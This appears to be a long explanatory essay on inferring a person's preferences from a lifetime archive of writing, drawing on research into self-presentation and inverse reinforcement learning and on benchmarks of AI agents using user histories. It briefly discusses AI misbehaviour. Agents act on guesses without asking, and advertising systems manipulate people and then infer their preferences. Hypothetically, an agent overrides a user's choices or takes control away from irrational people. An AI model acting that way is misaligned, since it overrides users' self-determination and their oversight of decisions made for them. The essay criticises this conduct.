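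The researchers' own test, IBA-Bench, uses 400 invented people. Each has lasting characteristics, such as background and personality, and passing ones, such as stress or a new role at work, which can contradict earlier behaviour. Language models wrote the people's histories and hid the evidence in them, so only about one exchange in a hundred is relevant to a given task. The assistant must then carry out one of 6,962 tasks, such as planning a trip or filling in the details of a food order, and other language models grade the result out of 100.

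| Assistant | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 69.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 70.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 66.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 inside Claude Code, a general-purpose agent | 62.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 inside Song and colleagues' own agent | 81.9 |
| Qwen3 4B, a very small model, inside the same agent | 78.7 |

Song and colleagues' agent searches the history several times before acting. It looks for passages about the task and for the user's writing style, usual trade-offs, repeated choices, and past complaints and corrections. It discards passages that reveal little about preferences and turns the rest into a plan for the task. With this help, a very small model outscored GPT-5.1 working alone, so much of the difficulty seems to lie in finding the relevant evidence and applying it. On leisure activities, however, GPT-5.1 alone scored 56.8 and the best version of the agent scored 54.2.

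These scores cover all the tasks, including those where nothing had changed, so they don't show how often an assistant follows a new preference over an old one. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. And a history written by one language model and graded by others is probably tidier than Ruth's email.

The wisdom tooth is also an easier case than most in a real archive, because everyone knows that gums heal. If Ruth orders soup three times in a week, she may have a sore mouth or may have gone off spicy food for good. An assistant ordering her dinner that week should choose soup in either case. The difference matters a month later, when she will want curry again if her mouth was sore but not if her tastes have changed. A better test would repeat each request after a week, a month and a year to check whether the assistant had stopped applying temporary preferences while keeping the lasting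 ones.

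## Separating self-presentation from preference

Even a recent and often repeated statement may not show an agent what Ruth wants, because she may have written it with a reader in mind. Self-presentation means shaping what one writes to make an impression on a reader, who can be oneself. It needn't involve lying. For example, Ruth often posts on a forum for freelance translators about the pleasure of having no boss. She means it, but she also likes to encourage newcomers, so she leaves out the weeks when no work comes in.

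Suppose an agent wants to know how much independence matters to her. It could go by any of four things, which don't quite agree.

| | Evidence | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| What she writes | Her forum posts | No salary is worth having a boss |
| What she believes about herself | A values questionnaire | Self-direction comes first |
| What she chooses | She turned down a staff job, but has relied on one client for nine years | She wants some independence and tolerates some dependence |
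| What she would endorse on reflection | Her answer after a week with the posts, the questionnaire and her invoices | She hates asking permission and doesn't mind having one client |

A person may write something different from what she believes because of who will read it. Her choices may differ from what her beliefs about herself would suggest because those beliefs are wrong, or because she was tired or short of money that week. She may also later wish she had chosen differently. The archive consists of what she wrote, so an agent has to infer from it what she would choose or endorse.

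### A model of the audience

Suppose Ruth makes five remarks in favour of independence per 10,000 words on the forum, and three per 10,000 words in her notebooks. The simplest model treats each rate as the sum of an underlying value and an audience effect:

5 = value + effect of the forum audience

3 = value + effect of the notebook audience

The underlying value here is the rate at which she would bring up independence if no reader, herself included, had any influence on her. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the forum effect is 2 higher than the notebook effect. That is all the two rates reveal, because there are two equations and three unknowns. All of these solutions fit:

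| Value | Forum effect | Notebook effect | What might be going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | +2 | She would like to be an independent person, and tells herself so in the notebook too |
| 3 | +2 | 0 | The notebook is candid and she exaggerates on the forum |
| 5 | 0 | −2 | The forum is candid, and at home she takes her independence for granted |

More text of the same kinds doesn't help, because it only makes the sum of the value and the forum effect more precise. With 10,000 words from the forum, chance alone makes the rate of 5 uncertain by about 2.2 either way. With a million words, the uncertainty falls to about 0.2, but a sum of exactly 5 still fits all three rows. Adding Ruth's emails to her sister gives a third equation but also a fourth unknown, the effect of writing to her sister. Each further audience also adds one equation and one unknown, so there is always one more unknown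 than there are equations.

Most people would pick the middle row without thinking about it, because they assume that people are truthful in their diaries. That may be a good assumption, but it isn't based on anything in the archive.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's result

The same difficulty applies to behaviour in general, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were writing about inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. These methods usually assume that people act in their own best interest, apart from random slips. But people also depart from their aims in systematic ways, such as by forgetting things or planning too short a distance ahead. A program therefore has two things to infer: a reward function, which says how good each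 action is for the person in each situation, and a planner, which turns those rewards into actions. The planner contains all of the person's good sense and all of their biases. Together they produce the policy, meaning what the person does in every situation:

planner(reward function) = policy

Armstrong and Mindermann start by assuming that the observer knows Ruth's whole policy and so could predict everything she would ever do, which no real observer could. Even then, the observer can't rule out any reward function, because for each one there is some planner that would turn it into exactly Ruth's behaviour. The proof takes one line, since a planner that ignores the rewards and simply outputs Ruth's policy always works.

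An agent that acts on its best guess about a person's values therefore takes a large risk. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this risk by regret, the gap between the best result the person could have had and the result the agent brings about. They apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the agent does, its regret would be at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

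The obvious reply is that most of these explanations are silly, and that a sensible program would prefer simple ones. This preference for simplicity is Occam's razor, and a standard way to make it exact is to measure an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The surprising part of the paper is that this doesn't help. Here are five explanations of why Ruth turned down the staff job, along with everything else she has ever done:

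| What Ruth wants | How she goes about it |
|---|---|
| Independence, among other things | Fairly well, with the usual human mistakes |
| Nothing | She just does what she does |
| Exactly what she does at each moment | Perfectly |
| To avoid everything she does | She picks the worst option every time |
| The opposite of everything in the top row | By the same fairly good method, turned upside down |

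Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce Ruth's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The three middle rows each add only a line or two of code to that description, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. The bottom row is the top row with two minus signs added, so the two are almost equally long, and we can't use simplicity to distinguish what Ruth wants from its exact opposite.

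The sensible explanation in the top row is probably longer than the three middle ones, because it has to describe her mistakes and their size. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, with an apparently larger effect for chocolate than for wine. A full account of one person's planner would need thousands of details like that. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The result also depends on measuring length in a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right answer is the shortest.

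This result proves that an observer needs some assumption about how people's actions relate to their wants, but not that a good assumption is hard to find. People routinely judge each other's motives and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and think that a small set of them plus enough data might be sufficient to infer what a person wants. For example, hardly anyone would object to assuming that nobody reliably pursues the opposite of what they want, and that assumption removes two of the rows.

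The milder cases are harder. People often exaggerate on forums and leave the obvious out of notebooks, so we can't use common sense to decide which explains a difference between the two.

The choice also matters more than it would in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, considers two physical theories that will always make identical predictions. Someone who only wants predictions can use either. Two accounts of Ruth's preferences can make identical predictions about everything she will do and still lead an agent to do different things for her. If the next job offer arrives while she is in hospital, an agent using one account would decline it, while an agent using the other would accept.

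### What a stated reason adds

Writing is behaviour too, so the theorem also applies to the archive. But unlike a record of bare actions, an archive includes people's own accounts of why they acted.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the difference with a game of poker. Alice holds a strong hand against Bob, who has been playing very confidently, and she calls instead of folding. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she would probably win. Or she may want Bob's affection, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and have guessed from his manner that she would probably lose. Her call fits both explanations, but we could tell them apart if we could look inside her head and see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner.

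Ruth's entry about the staff job offers something like that look inside: "Better paid, but I'd have to ask permission to see a dentist." Without it, an observer might think the commute had put her off. Armstrong and Mindermann add the condition that the labels inside Alice's head have to mean what they seem to mean. For the notebook, this means that the reason Ruth wrote down has to be the reason she had. If she was really afraid of failing her probation period, needing permission to see a dentist would be a more comfortable explanation, even in a notebook no one else read.

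### Where the missing equation could come from

One source is other people. Suppose researchers had studied many translators and found that the notebook effect averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1 between people, and that the forum effect averages +1, with a standard deviation of 2. Ruth's notebook then suggests a value of 3 and her forum posts a value of 4. The notebook deserves four times the weight, because weights should be proportional to one over the squared standard deviation. If the two effects are unrelated, the combined estimate is

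(4 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 3.2

with a standard deviation of about .9. A value anywhere from about 1.4 to 5 remains plausible, and no amount of further text from the forum or the notebook would narrow that. The uncertainty now comes from how much people differ in the way they respond to an audience.

Nobody has these figures, and getting them would require knowing the translators' real values. Researchers would probably use questionnaires for that, but people also consider how their answers will make them look when they fill in questionnaires.

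Writing for a variety of audiences also helps separate self-presentation from preference. If audience effects vary randomly and average to zero, averaging over more audiences reduces an error that more words to the same audiences would leave. If the effects have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is 1 with four audiences and 0.5 with sixteen. But if Ruth wants everyone, including herself, to see her as independent, that wish shifts her writing for all sixteen audiences, and averaging doesn't remove the shift.

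It may be more useful to ask which of Ruth's readers could have recognized a false claim. Her sister knows what she earns and how often she gives in to her main client, but nobody on the forum does. A claim Ruth makes to her sister as well as to the forum deserves more weight than one she makes only to strangers.

Choices that cost money help separate preference from self-presentation, because claiming to hold a value usually costs nothing. Suppose the staff job paid £6,000 a year more than Ruth was making. If she only wanted to sound independent, she could have praised independence on the forum and taken the job anyway. Turning it down suggests that everything she got from refusing was worth at least £6,000 a year to her. That includes being able to tell the forum, so the figure is a minimum for independence and image together. If she told nobody, image can account for less of it. The inference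 also assumes that she understood what she was giving up. Armstrong and Mindermann say that assumptions of this kind about her planner can't be avoided.

Finally, one can ask her. Her answer also has an audience, whose effect on it is unknown, but one can vary a single factor in a question, which isn't possible with old text. Asking "Would you have turned it down if nobody could ever find out?" is a better way to tell whether she values independence or wants to look independent than reading many more forum posts, provided that she can imagine the situation honestly.

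### Facebook profiles and ideal selves

The audience effects so far have been hypothetical. To measure the size of such effects in real profiles, Back and colleagues (2010), in *Facebook Profiles Reflect Actual Personality, Not Self-Idealization*, tested whether people's profiles show what they are like or what they would like to be like. They recruited 133 Facebook users in Texas and 103 users of two similar sites in Germany, all aged 17 to 22. They saved each profile before mentioning social networks to its owner, so that nobody could edit it first. In each country, nine or ten students then looked through all the local profiles and rated each owner's Big Five traits.

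The owners rated themselves twice, once as they were and once as they would ideally like to be. In the American group, four friends also rated each owner, and the researchers combined these ratings with the self-ratings to measure actual personality. Each correlation in the table excludes whatever the actual and ideal ratings had in common.

| Trait | Observers' impressions and actual personality | Observers' impressions and ideal self |
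|---|---|---|
| Openness | .37 | .11 |
| Extraversion | .32 | .01 |
| Conscientiousness | .26 | −.02 |
| Agreeableness | .20 | .08 |
| Neuroticism | .13 | .11 |

None of the correlations with the ideal self was statistically significant. Back and colleagues conclude that people don't use their profiles to promote an idealized self. They had suggested beforehand that doing so would be difficult because friends also write on the profile and would notice if it described somebody else.

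The result is good evidence that profiles are not mostly fantasy, but weaker evidence that they contain no idealization, because with 236 people a true correlation of .2 could easily be measured as .11. For neuroticism, the profiles were about as closely related to how calm people wanted to be as to how calm they were, and neither relationship was clear.

Correlations also can't detect polishing that everyone does to the same degree. *e-Perceptions*, Vazire and Gosling's earlier study of personal websites, offers some sign of this. Eleven observers rated the people behind 89 sites quite accurately, but their impressions were somewhat too favourable for extraversion and agreeableness.

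In the German group, "actual personality" was measured only by self-report, so observers' ratings that matched a mistaken self-image could have counted as accurate. The observers in both countries rated traits rather than values, and they saw photos and friends' comments as well as writing. Neither study tested whether people on a forum exaggerate their commitment to a value such as independence.

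### Politicians in public and in private

A few politicians, including Saddam Hussein, have left both a large public record and a private one that outsiders can read. Saddam had thousands of his meetings and telephone calls recorded, and American forces found the recordings after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Political scientists used software to analyze 58,000 words of his private talk and 330,000 words of his public speeches on foreign affairs, counting, for example, how often he used hostile and cooperative verbs for other countries' actions and for his own. They compared his public and private scores on four measures, for world affairs in general and for three enemies separately. In 13 of the 16 comparisons, the two scores were within one standard deviation of each other, based on the variation among a group of world leaders. Two leaders picked at random would come that close about half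 the time, so the match between Saddam's public and private talk was good but imperfect.

The main exception was that Saddam spoke with more certainty and fewer qualifications in public than in private. Ruth may likewise sound much surer of a view in her forum posts than she would in private, even if she holds the same view in both places.

Research on John F. Kennedy is mixed on whether public words can reveal private beliefs. Jonathan Renshon's 2009 comparison of Kennedy's public and private statements supports the idea that they can, but an earlier analysis of the Cuban missile crisis found that Kennedy was belligerent in private at first.

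Politicians' public statements may be a better guide to their preferences than most people's, because other governments act on them and bluffing is risky. Saddam's "private" records also had an audience of ministers and advisers, whom he may have wanted to impress as much as he did the public. In the model, these records add another equation but also another unknown, which is how much he shaped his words for that audience. A diary might have been more candid, or he might have written it to impress himself.

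### What people get wrong about themselves

Even if Ruth wrote for no reader, she could still be mistaken about herself. In the experiment behind her theory of who knows what about a person, Vazire had 165 volunteers rate themselves and collected ratings of each from four friends and up to four strangers. She also needed measures that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. To measure anxiety, she had the volunteers give a two-minute speech about what they liked and disliked about their bodies, on camera and in front of a stern experimenter. Coders later watched for nervous movements of the hands and mouth. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010), the volunteers also took an IQ test and joined a leaderless group discussion, which showed who took charge.

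People rated their own anxiety and self-esteem more accurately than their friends did, but friends were more accurate about their intelligence and creativity. Self-ratings and friends' ratings were equally accurate for talkativeness and assertiveness.

*Knowing Me, Knowing You*, by Vazire and Mehl, found a similar pattern in everyday behaviour. It compared self-ratings and ratings by friends and family with what participants did. For four days, participants carried a recorder that switched itself on and off. Overall, the two kinds of rating were about equally accurate (Vazire, *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge*, National Humanities Center, 2010). But participants were better judges of how much they argued, and those close to them were better judges of how often they went to class.

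Neither experiment measured preferences. In the essay, Vazire says people typically know their own preferences, hopes and fears better than anyone else does, but also get their preferences wrong and mispredict what will make them happy. By Vazire's theory, Ruth should be a good judge of whether she dreads asking for permission, because that is a feeling, but a worse judge of whether she is generous, because the answer matters so much to her. A notebook full of remarks about generosity would therefore need more checking against her actions, such as what she gives away, than a notebook full of remarks about dread would.

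Readers also make mistakes about which value a text expresses. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used texts from two collections in which people or language models had labelled the value each text expressed. Other people rated how similar each text was to their own thoughts, and the study compared these ratings with the same people's scores on a Schwartz questionnaire. If a label is right, people who hold that value should find the text more like themselves. This was true of only 5% of the texts in one collection and 10% in the other.

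The labels may be better than those figures make them look. In the researchers' own collection, a text passed only if its correlation with a value was above .3, in groups averaging 46 people. If the same standard applied here, a text with a true correlation of .2 would have failed about three times out of four. One sentence is like one item on a questionnaire, and many weak items can add up to a decent measure. Still, agreeing with an appealing sentence about freedom is poor evidence that someone puts freedom first, and posting one may not be much better evidence.

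### Why choices aren't a clean standard either

Even if a person's words are unreliable, looking only at their actions can also mislead. Economists call the preferences people report stated preferences, and those inferred from choices revealed preferences. Inferring preferences from choices assumes that people choose rationally. As Armstrong and Mindermann say, someone who fails to reach an achievable goal didn't necessarily want to fail.

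People also want different things at different times. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, concerns online services that optimise for engagement when their users have inconsistent preferences. It cites a study of online DVD rentals with the title "Highbrow films gather dust", and work by the economist David Laibson on how people discount the future. A common version of Laibson's model gives anything that isn't immediate an extra discount:

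appeal now = immediate pleasure + *b* × later benefit

Suppose *b* is one half for Ruth. A documentary would give her 2 units of pleasure on the evening she watches it and 8 afterwards, because she would be glad to have seen it. A comedy would give her 6 that evening and 1 afterwards. On Sunday she chooses a film for Friday. All the pleasure is still in the future, so the documentary scores half of 10, or 5, and the comedy half of 7, or 3.5. She puts the documentary on her list. On Friday evening, the documentary scores 2 + 4 = 6 and the comedy 6 + 0.5 = 6.5, so she watches the comedy.

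Ruth will appear to prefer comedies to a service that counts what she watches, and documentaries to one that goes by her list. Both services use real choices. Sunday's choice may be the more considered one, or the list may be a way of presenting herself to herself, since people also list documentaries because they like to think of themselves as the sort of person who watches them. The model can't be used to decide which inference is right, because it leaves open whether the extra discount on the future is a mistake or part of what Ruth wants.

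A service can also cause the choices it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann mention advertising systems that manipulate people into buying something and then infer that those people really like it. An agent that keeps offering Ruth comedies and counts the evenings she accepts could do the same.

The most direct test of an archive would compare what people write with their own private searches and bank statements. Published comparisons like this are hard to find. Boyd and colleagues noted in 2015 that researchers were beginning to get purchase and movement records, but they took their own measures of behaviour from people's essays and Facebook posts. The nearest evidence comes from Park and colleagues, who found that two-hour interviews didn't improve predictions of how people used real money in economic games, though such games differ greatly from household spending.

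Searches and spending would need interpreting as well. Ruth looks up alarming side effects every day because she translates drug leaflets, and she spends more on rent than on anything she loves. The useful evidence would be purchases she could easily have skipped and searches that had nothing to do with her work. A good study would score people's public and private writing separately and test which better predicted how they used spare money and free evenings. That would give a first real estimate of the audience effects in the model.

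### Whether an archive is more candid than a survey

Boyd and colleagues argue for using people's own words because a questionnaire contains only the questions that researchers thought to ask. Checking one questionnaire against another may show only how two parts of someone's self-image fit together. An old archive has two further advantages. Ruth wrote most of hers with no idea that software would one day profile her, so she wasn't trying to make an impression on the profiler, though she may have been trying to make one on other readers. Her writing is also dated, so researchers can use her 1998 notebook to judge whether she was happy that year, instead of relying on a survey answer that may be shaped by what she has told herself since.

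Boyd and colleagues also found that value words were related to many more of the activities people mentioned on Facebook than survey scores were, even after they removed words that appeared in both the value and activity lists. But the activities came from the same posts as the values, so the link may show only that people present themselves consistently.

One of their examples, the participant whose 84-word essay scored so high on work, can be read against them. The essay describes someone who keeps a moral standing with everyone, works hard, earns money honestly and stays positive. Boyd and colleagues say that the survey showed no particularly strong values in this person. Yet the person's survey score for power was far below their own average (−1.72), and their highest scores were for self-direction (+.88) and hedonism (+.61), well above benevolence (+.08). The essay shows hardly any interest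 in pleasure. The participant may have ticked boxes carelessly, but it is at least as likely that they left pleasure out when writing about "values" and answered more frankly when asked about it directly.

That is the main argument for the survey, along with the fact that no friend or client will see the result. Most of Yun and colleagues' participants thought the survey had represented them better than their chats had, though they were choosing between two imperfect charts.

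Whether people are more candid in the archive or the survey probably depends on the subject. The archive should be better for things they did and have since reinterpreted, and for worries they confided at the time, while the survey should be better for things that are embarrassing to volunteer but easy to admit when asked. The archive's advantage may shrink once Ruth learns that an agent reads her notebooks, because she may then write with that reader in mind. The agent should record that date and treat what she wrote after it more cautiously.

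### Which self should count

For some tasks, it is easy to tell which evidence about a person an agent should follow. If Ruth asks for help with a forum post, the agent should write as the person she is on the forum, exaggerations included. If it has to guess how much milk she will use, it should go by what she buys, even if she says she is cutting down. The choice is harder when the agent acts for her on something important and her words, habits and self-image conflict.

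Her considered judgment then has the best claim, because it is the only one of the four that can take the other three into account. But it isn't fixed. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which people disagreed about which choice in a gamble was rational, and sometimes changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one answer. Even the order of the questions can change how people assess their own values. An agent that leads Ruth through her archive in a certain order, with fluent commentary, could lead her to the judgment it expected.

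One safeguard is to check whether an answer stays the same when the evidence is presented differently. Ruth could review the evidence twice, a few weeks apart, starting once with the evidence for independence and once with the evidence for security. If she says both times that what she minds is asking permission, that answer is worth relying on. If her answer changes with the order of the evidence, she doesn't have a settled preference, and it would be a mistake to record one.

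Looking for the real Ruth underneath is also dangerous. A program that assumes her choices are full of mistakes can explain away any choice that conflicts with its theory of her, without asking her about it. Armstrong and Mindermann recognize that a robot that best served people's preferences would take control away from them whenever they were irrational. They acknowledge that their mathematics does not yet account for self-determination. Ruth may well want to make her own bad decisions, and an agent that hid the comedies to improve her Friday evenings would have ignored one of the things she cares about most.

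So a profile shouldn't combine the four kinds of evidence into one score for independence. It can record that she praises independence more on the forum than in her notebooks, that she ranks it first on a questionnaire, that she once gave up £6,000 a year and has kept the same client for nine years, and that when asked, she said it was about the dentist.

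## Deciding when an agent should act on inferred preferences

An agent with access to Ruth's profile has to decide, many times a day, whether to act on an inference about her, offer it as a suggestion or ask her. That decision should depend on both how often such inferences are right and how much harm a mistake would do. Booking the wrong restaurant would do much less harm than sending the wrong reply to an estranged brother.

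### How assistants use a person's history

The most direct method is to put the whole history into the prompt. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) notes that some models can now read over a million tokens at once, enough for long conversations plus a good deal of search and social media activity. It also reports that Google's Gemini can draw on a user's entire web search history and that the Meta AI app tailors its answers using Facebook and Instagram activity. But thirty years of email can exceed a million tokens, and reading it all for every request is slow.

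Retrieval compares the request with each stored passage by meaning and adds only the closest ones to the prompt. If Ruth asks for a hotel in Lyon, it will probably find her emails about other hotels, but it may miss a notebook entry about lying awake above a noisy street.

A third method keeps a written memory. A language model reads each conversation, extracts short statements such as "prefers small hotels", and stores them for later prompts. Mem0, MemOS and Zep are commercial systems of this kind that developers can add to their assistants. Agents that run on a person's own computer, such as Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, also tend to rely on memory inserted into the prompt, according to *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (Gan, Tang and Liu, 2026).

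Finally, developers can train a model on the person's data, so that it learns her habits and doesn't have to look them up. Jain and colleagues describe an experiment in which chatbots were trained on individuals' social media posts. Many participants found the chatbots creepy, invasive or uncanny.

### What agents infer and what they fail to ask

Suppose Ruth says, "Book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow." Her history can show which restaurant she means, but not what time she wants to eat or how many people are coming. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this distinction, using 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps and a log of 3,051 past events. Each missing detail either can be determined from the log or is known only to the user. A language model plays the user, a fictional person called Jordan Avery, and answers questions but volunteers no information.

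Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven models tested, carried out 92% of the required operations but got everything right in only 48% of the tasks. It made the right choice 76% of the time when the answer was in the log but 51% of the time when it had to ask, mainly because it asked for only 44% of the details it had no way of knowing. About a third of the questions it did ask were unnecessary. In one failure, an agent booking a round trip accepted the travel dates the app had already filled in, without treating them as a choice. Another model, Qwen 3.8-27B, often considered asking but then reasoned its way to a guess.

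A longer history didn't fix this. For Qwen 3.8-27B, the fifty most relevant events raised accuracy on inferable details from 35% to 63%, and the rest of the log added nothing. As the history grew, the model also asked about fewer of the details it could learn only by asking, down from 34% to 21%. An agent with a lifetime of someone's writing might be more likely to guess, because it can always find something that looks relevant.

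Ning and colleagues also tried telling agents to look for ambiguities and ask about them before starting. Claude Sonnet 5 then completed 54% of tasks instead of 39%, and asked for 85% of the details it needed instead of 26%. But the instruction made it ask more without making it better at judging when to ask, and more than half of its questions were now unnecessary.

### Recovering a preference from behaviour

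Agents often fail to extract a preference even when the history contains it. *ADAPTARENA* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026) sets 480 tasks on copies of a shop, a discussion forum and a map website. For example, an agent might have to say how long a journey will take for someone who always cycles, when only a recording of earlier sessions shows that they cycle. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 8% of tasks with no history, 16% with the history and 83% when the researchers told it the relevant preference. People who looked through a sample of the recordings identified the preference 86% of the time, so the recordings did contain the information. A better design might score higher than 16%, because this agent received only two earlier sessions, which a small model, GPT-5 nano, interpreted.

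A harder problem is to apply a preference to something the person has never done. Yoon, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling*, give the example of a user who has chosen a cheap restaurant, a free attraction and a compact car and now wants a flight. The agent should infer economy class, although the history contains no flights. These are GPT-5's scores out of 100 when the request itself gave no clue:

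| What GPT-5 had to work with | User had made the same choice several times | User had never made this choice |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 53 | 21 |
| Retrieved passages | 32 | 17 |
| Statements stored by Mem0 | 38 | 20 |
| A tested hypothesis about the user | 82 | 40 |

The last row shows Yoon and colleagues' own method. After every session, a model proposes a general description of the user's preferences, and a second step checks it against all past choices before storing it. This did much better than looking up old choices, which is encouraging for anyone building a profile from an archive. But even the best method failed on more than half of new choices.

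### Real people and invented ones

*Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 54 models could predict 42 people's answers to 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. The participants logged what they ate, bought, watched and did for 28 to 44 days. The models averaged 35% without any information about the person and 47% with the full log. The best reached 55%. When the models also received a description of each person and a vague summary of their survey answers, the best score, by GPT-6 Astra, was still only 73%.

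The participants were real people, but models wrote about half of the events in their logs. The researchers used these events to fill gaps and planted clues to the survey answers in them. When four models were given only the real events, their accuracy fell by 2 to 11 points, so some of the benefit of the logs came from the planted clues.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models could tell when someone would welcome help. Fifteen participants had marked 254 moments and had wanted help at 111 of them. Working from text, the ten models had F1 scores between 54% and 71%, where both missed moments and false alarms count against the score. Predicting "yes" every time would have scored 61%, and four of the models did worse than that. Even the best model identified the participant's reason for wanting help in only about two cases in five. These results are weak support for an agent that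 offers help unasked.

The other tests used invented people, including the 400 in Song and colleagues' test. Ning and colleagues took Jordan from an existing phone simulator and, where the evidence for one of Jordan's preferences was weak or mixed, revised the log until the evidence was clear. Shin and colleagues told a language model what each of ten personas preferred, then had it generate their histories. Yoon and colleagues assembled many of their users from separate conversations and made sure that choices supporting a preference always outnumbered those against it.

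Tests built on invented users usually count the consistent pattern as the right answer, but real people depart from their patterns. Suppose Ruth goes to her usual restaurant on seven Fridays out of ten. An agent that always books that restaurant will be wrong three times in ten, but a test built on an invented user would score the agent at 100%. The problem is worse for new kinds of choice. Ruth may have bought the cheaper boiler so that she could afford a better flight, but nobody can check whether an invented user would have flown economy. These scores show how well agents recover a pattern, and probably overstate how often they would satisfy a real person.

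### Steering answers by a value profile

An agent can also use a profile to decide what to emphasise when it gives advice. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) did this with Schwartz's nineteen values. They took 152 very different profiles from questionnaires that 959 Americans had filled in, and wrote 1,501 dilemmas in which two values conflict. In a sample of real chatbot conversations, a quarter of the requests for personal advice contained such a conflict.

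Their method first scores every value for the question at hand:

score = importance to the user × relevance to the question

Importance is the centred questionnaire score, and relevance is 0, 0.5 or 1. Suppose another client offers Ruth a staff job and she asks for advice. This table uses her centred scores from the shortened questionnaire and invented figures for relevance:

| Value | Importance to Ruth | Relevance | Score |
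|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | +0.8 | 1 | +0.8 |
| Benevolence | +0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Security | +0.2 | 1 | +0.2 |
| Power | −1.4 | 0.5 | −0.7 |

The prompt then tells the model to favour the two highest-scoring values, self-direction and security, and to give power low priority. It leaves out benevolence because this question doesn't involve it, even though Ruth cares about benevolence more than security.

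Poole and Jahanbakhsh had another model rate how strongly each answer expressed each value, then correlated those ratings with the user's own priorities. The average correlation was .13 both with no personal information and with the user's demographics. It was .29 with the complete value profile and .37 with only the values selected as relevant. Adding a small set of trained weights for each value raised it to .52.

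Human readers noticed a much smaller difference, rating the targeted values at 4.62 on a six-point scale in answers written with the selected-values prompt and 4.44 in ordinary answers. Both human and automatic raters judged the reasoning slightly weaker in the most strongly steered answers. The study measured whether the advice reflected people's values but did not measure whether it helped them.

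The profiles came from questionnaires. A profile inferred from Ruth's archive would have its own errors. If it listed her worry about money as a commitment to security, the agent would keep steering her towards the safe option. Poole and Jahanbakhsh add that advice matched to someone's values is likely to be more persuasive, whatever the adviser's intentions. A mistaken profile could therefore lead to bad advice that Ruth finds unusually convincing.

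### When to ask

If an agent acts without asking, its expected loss is the chance that it is wrong multiplied by what the mistake would cost. If it asks, it uses up a little of the user's time and patience. It should therefore ask when

chance of error × cost of error > cost of asking

The figures below are invented, with every cost converted to pounds.

| Decision | Chance of error | Cost of error | Expected loss | Cost of asking | What to do |
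|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which restaurant is Ruth's usual | 10% | £5 | £0.50 | £1 | Book it |
| What time, and for how many | 60% | £5 | £3 | £1 | Ask |
| Which party to give £50 to | 5% | £500 | £25 | £1 | Ask |
| How to answer her brother | 30% | £10,000 | £3,000 | £5 | Ask |

Booking the wrong restaurant does little harm because Ruth can cancel. If the restaurant charged £60 for a missed booking and she noticed the mistake too late to cancel, a 10% chance of error would cost £6 on average, and the agent should ask her about the restaurant too.

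Political donations are different because the archive may reveal Ruth's politics quite well. Philosophybear's classifier could usually tell a regular of a socialist forum from a regular of a general one. But the agent could know which party Ruth supports without knowing which candidate she would fund, how much she would give, or whether she gives money to politicians at all. A mistake could also put her name on a public list of donors to a cause she opposes. The agent should act alone only if its chance of error is no higher than the burden of asking divided by the harm of a mistake. Here that limit is 1/500, or 0.2%, and no method in this field comes close to meeting it.

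Ruth hasn't spoken to her brother since their father's funeral, and now he has emailed to suggest lunch. The £10,000 in this case only stands for "a great deal", but the conclusion would be the same at a tenth of that. The archive is a poor guide to what she wants. She wrote angry notebook entries about him at the time of the funeral and nothing since, which could mean that she has stopped caring or that she finds it too painful to write about. The agent should tell her that he has written and ask whether she wants help with a reply. A warm draft ready to send would push her towards accepting, and filing his message under low priority would also be acting on a guess.

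The rule assumes that Ruth's answer settles the matter. If she might answer carelessly, the agent should count only how much her answer would reduce the chance of error. An answer can also be useful more than once. Asking whether she wants an aisle seat may not be worthwhile for one short flight, but it is if her answer will apply to the next twenty.

The chance of error is the hardest number to obtain. A model's stated confidence is unreliable, since GPT-4o's barely fell as Piastra and Catellani took away its evidence. A better measure is how often Ruth has corrected the agent's last hundred decisions of the same kind. That works for restaurants but not for her estranged brother, because the agent has too few similar decisions to count. Fortunately, precision matters least when the stakes are highest, because the agent should ask about her brother whether its chance of error is 30% or 1%.

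### What a correlation of .3 can justify

Language models without special training have typically achieved a validity correlation of .3 when inferring traits. Suppose a program scores people's writing for how much they like quiet, its scores correlate at .3 with how strongly they prefer a quiet hotel to a central one, and half of people prefer the quiet one. If Ruth's score is above average, the chance that she prefers a quiet hotel is about 60%. The formula is the same one that gives the chance of ordering two people correctly.

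That is enough to justify listing quiet hotels first. Out of a hundred people with above-average scores, sixty find what they want sooner and forty scroll a little further. If each gains or loses ten seconds, the group saves 200 seconds overall. Everyone can still choose any hotel, and the agent doesn't interrupt anyone.

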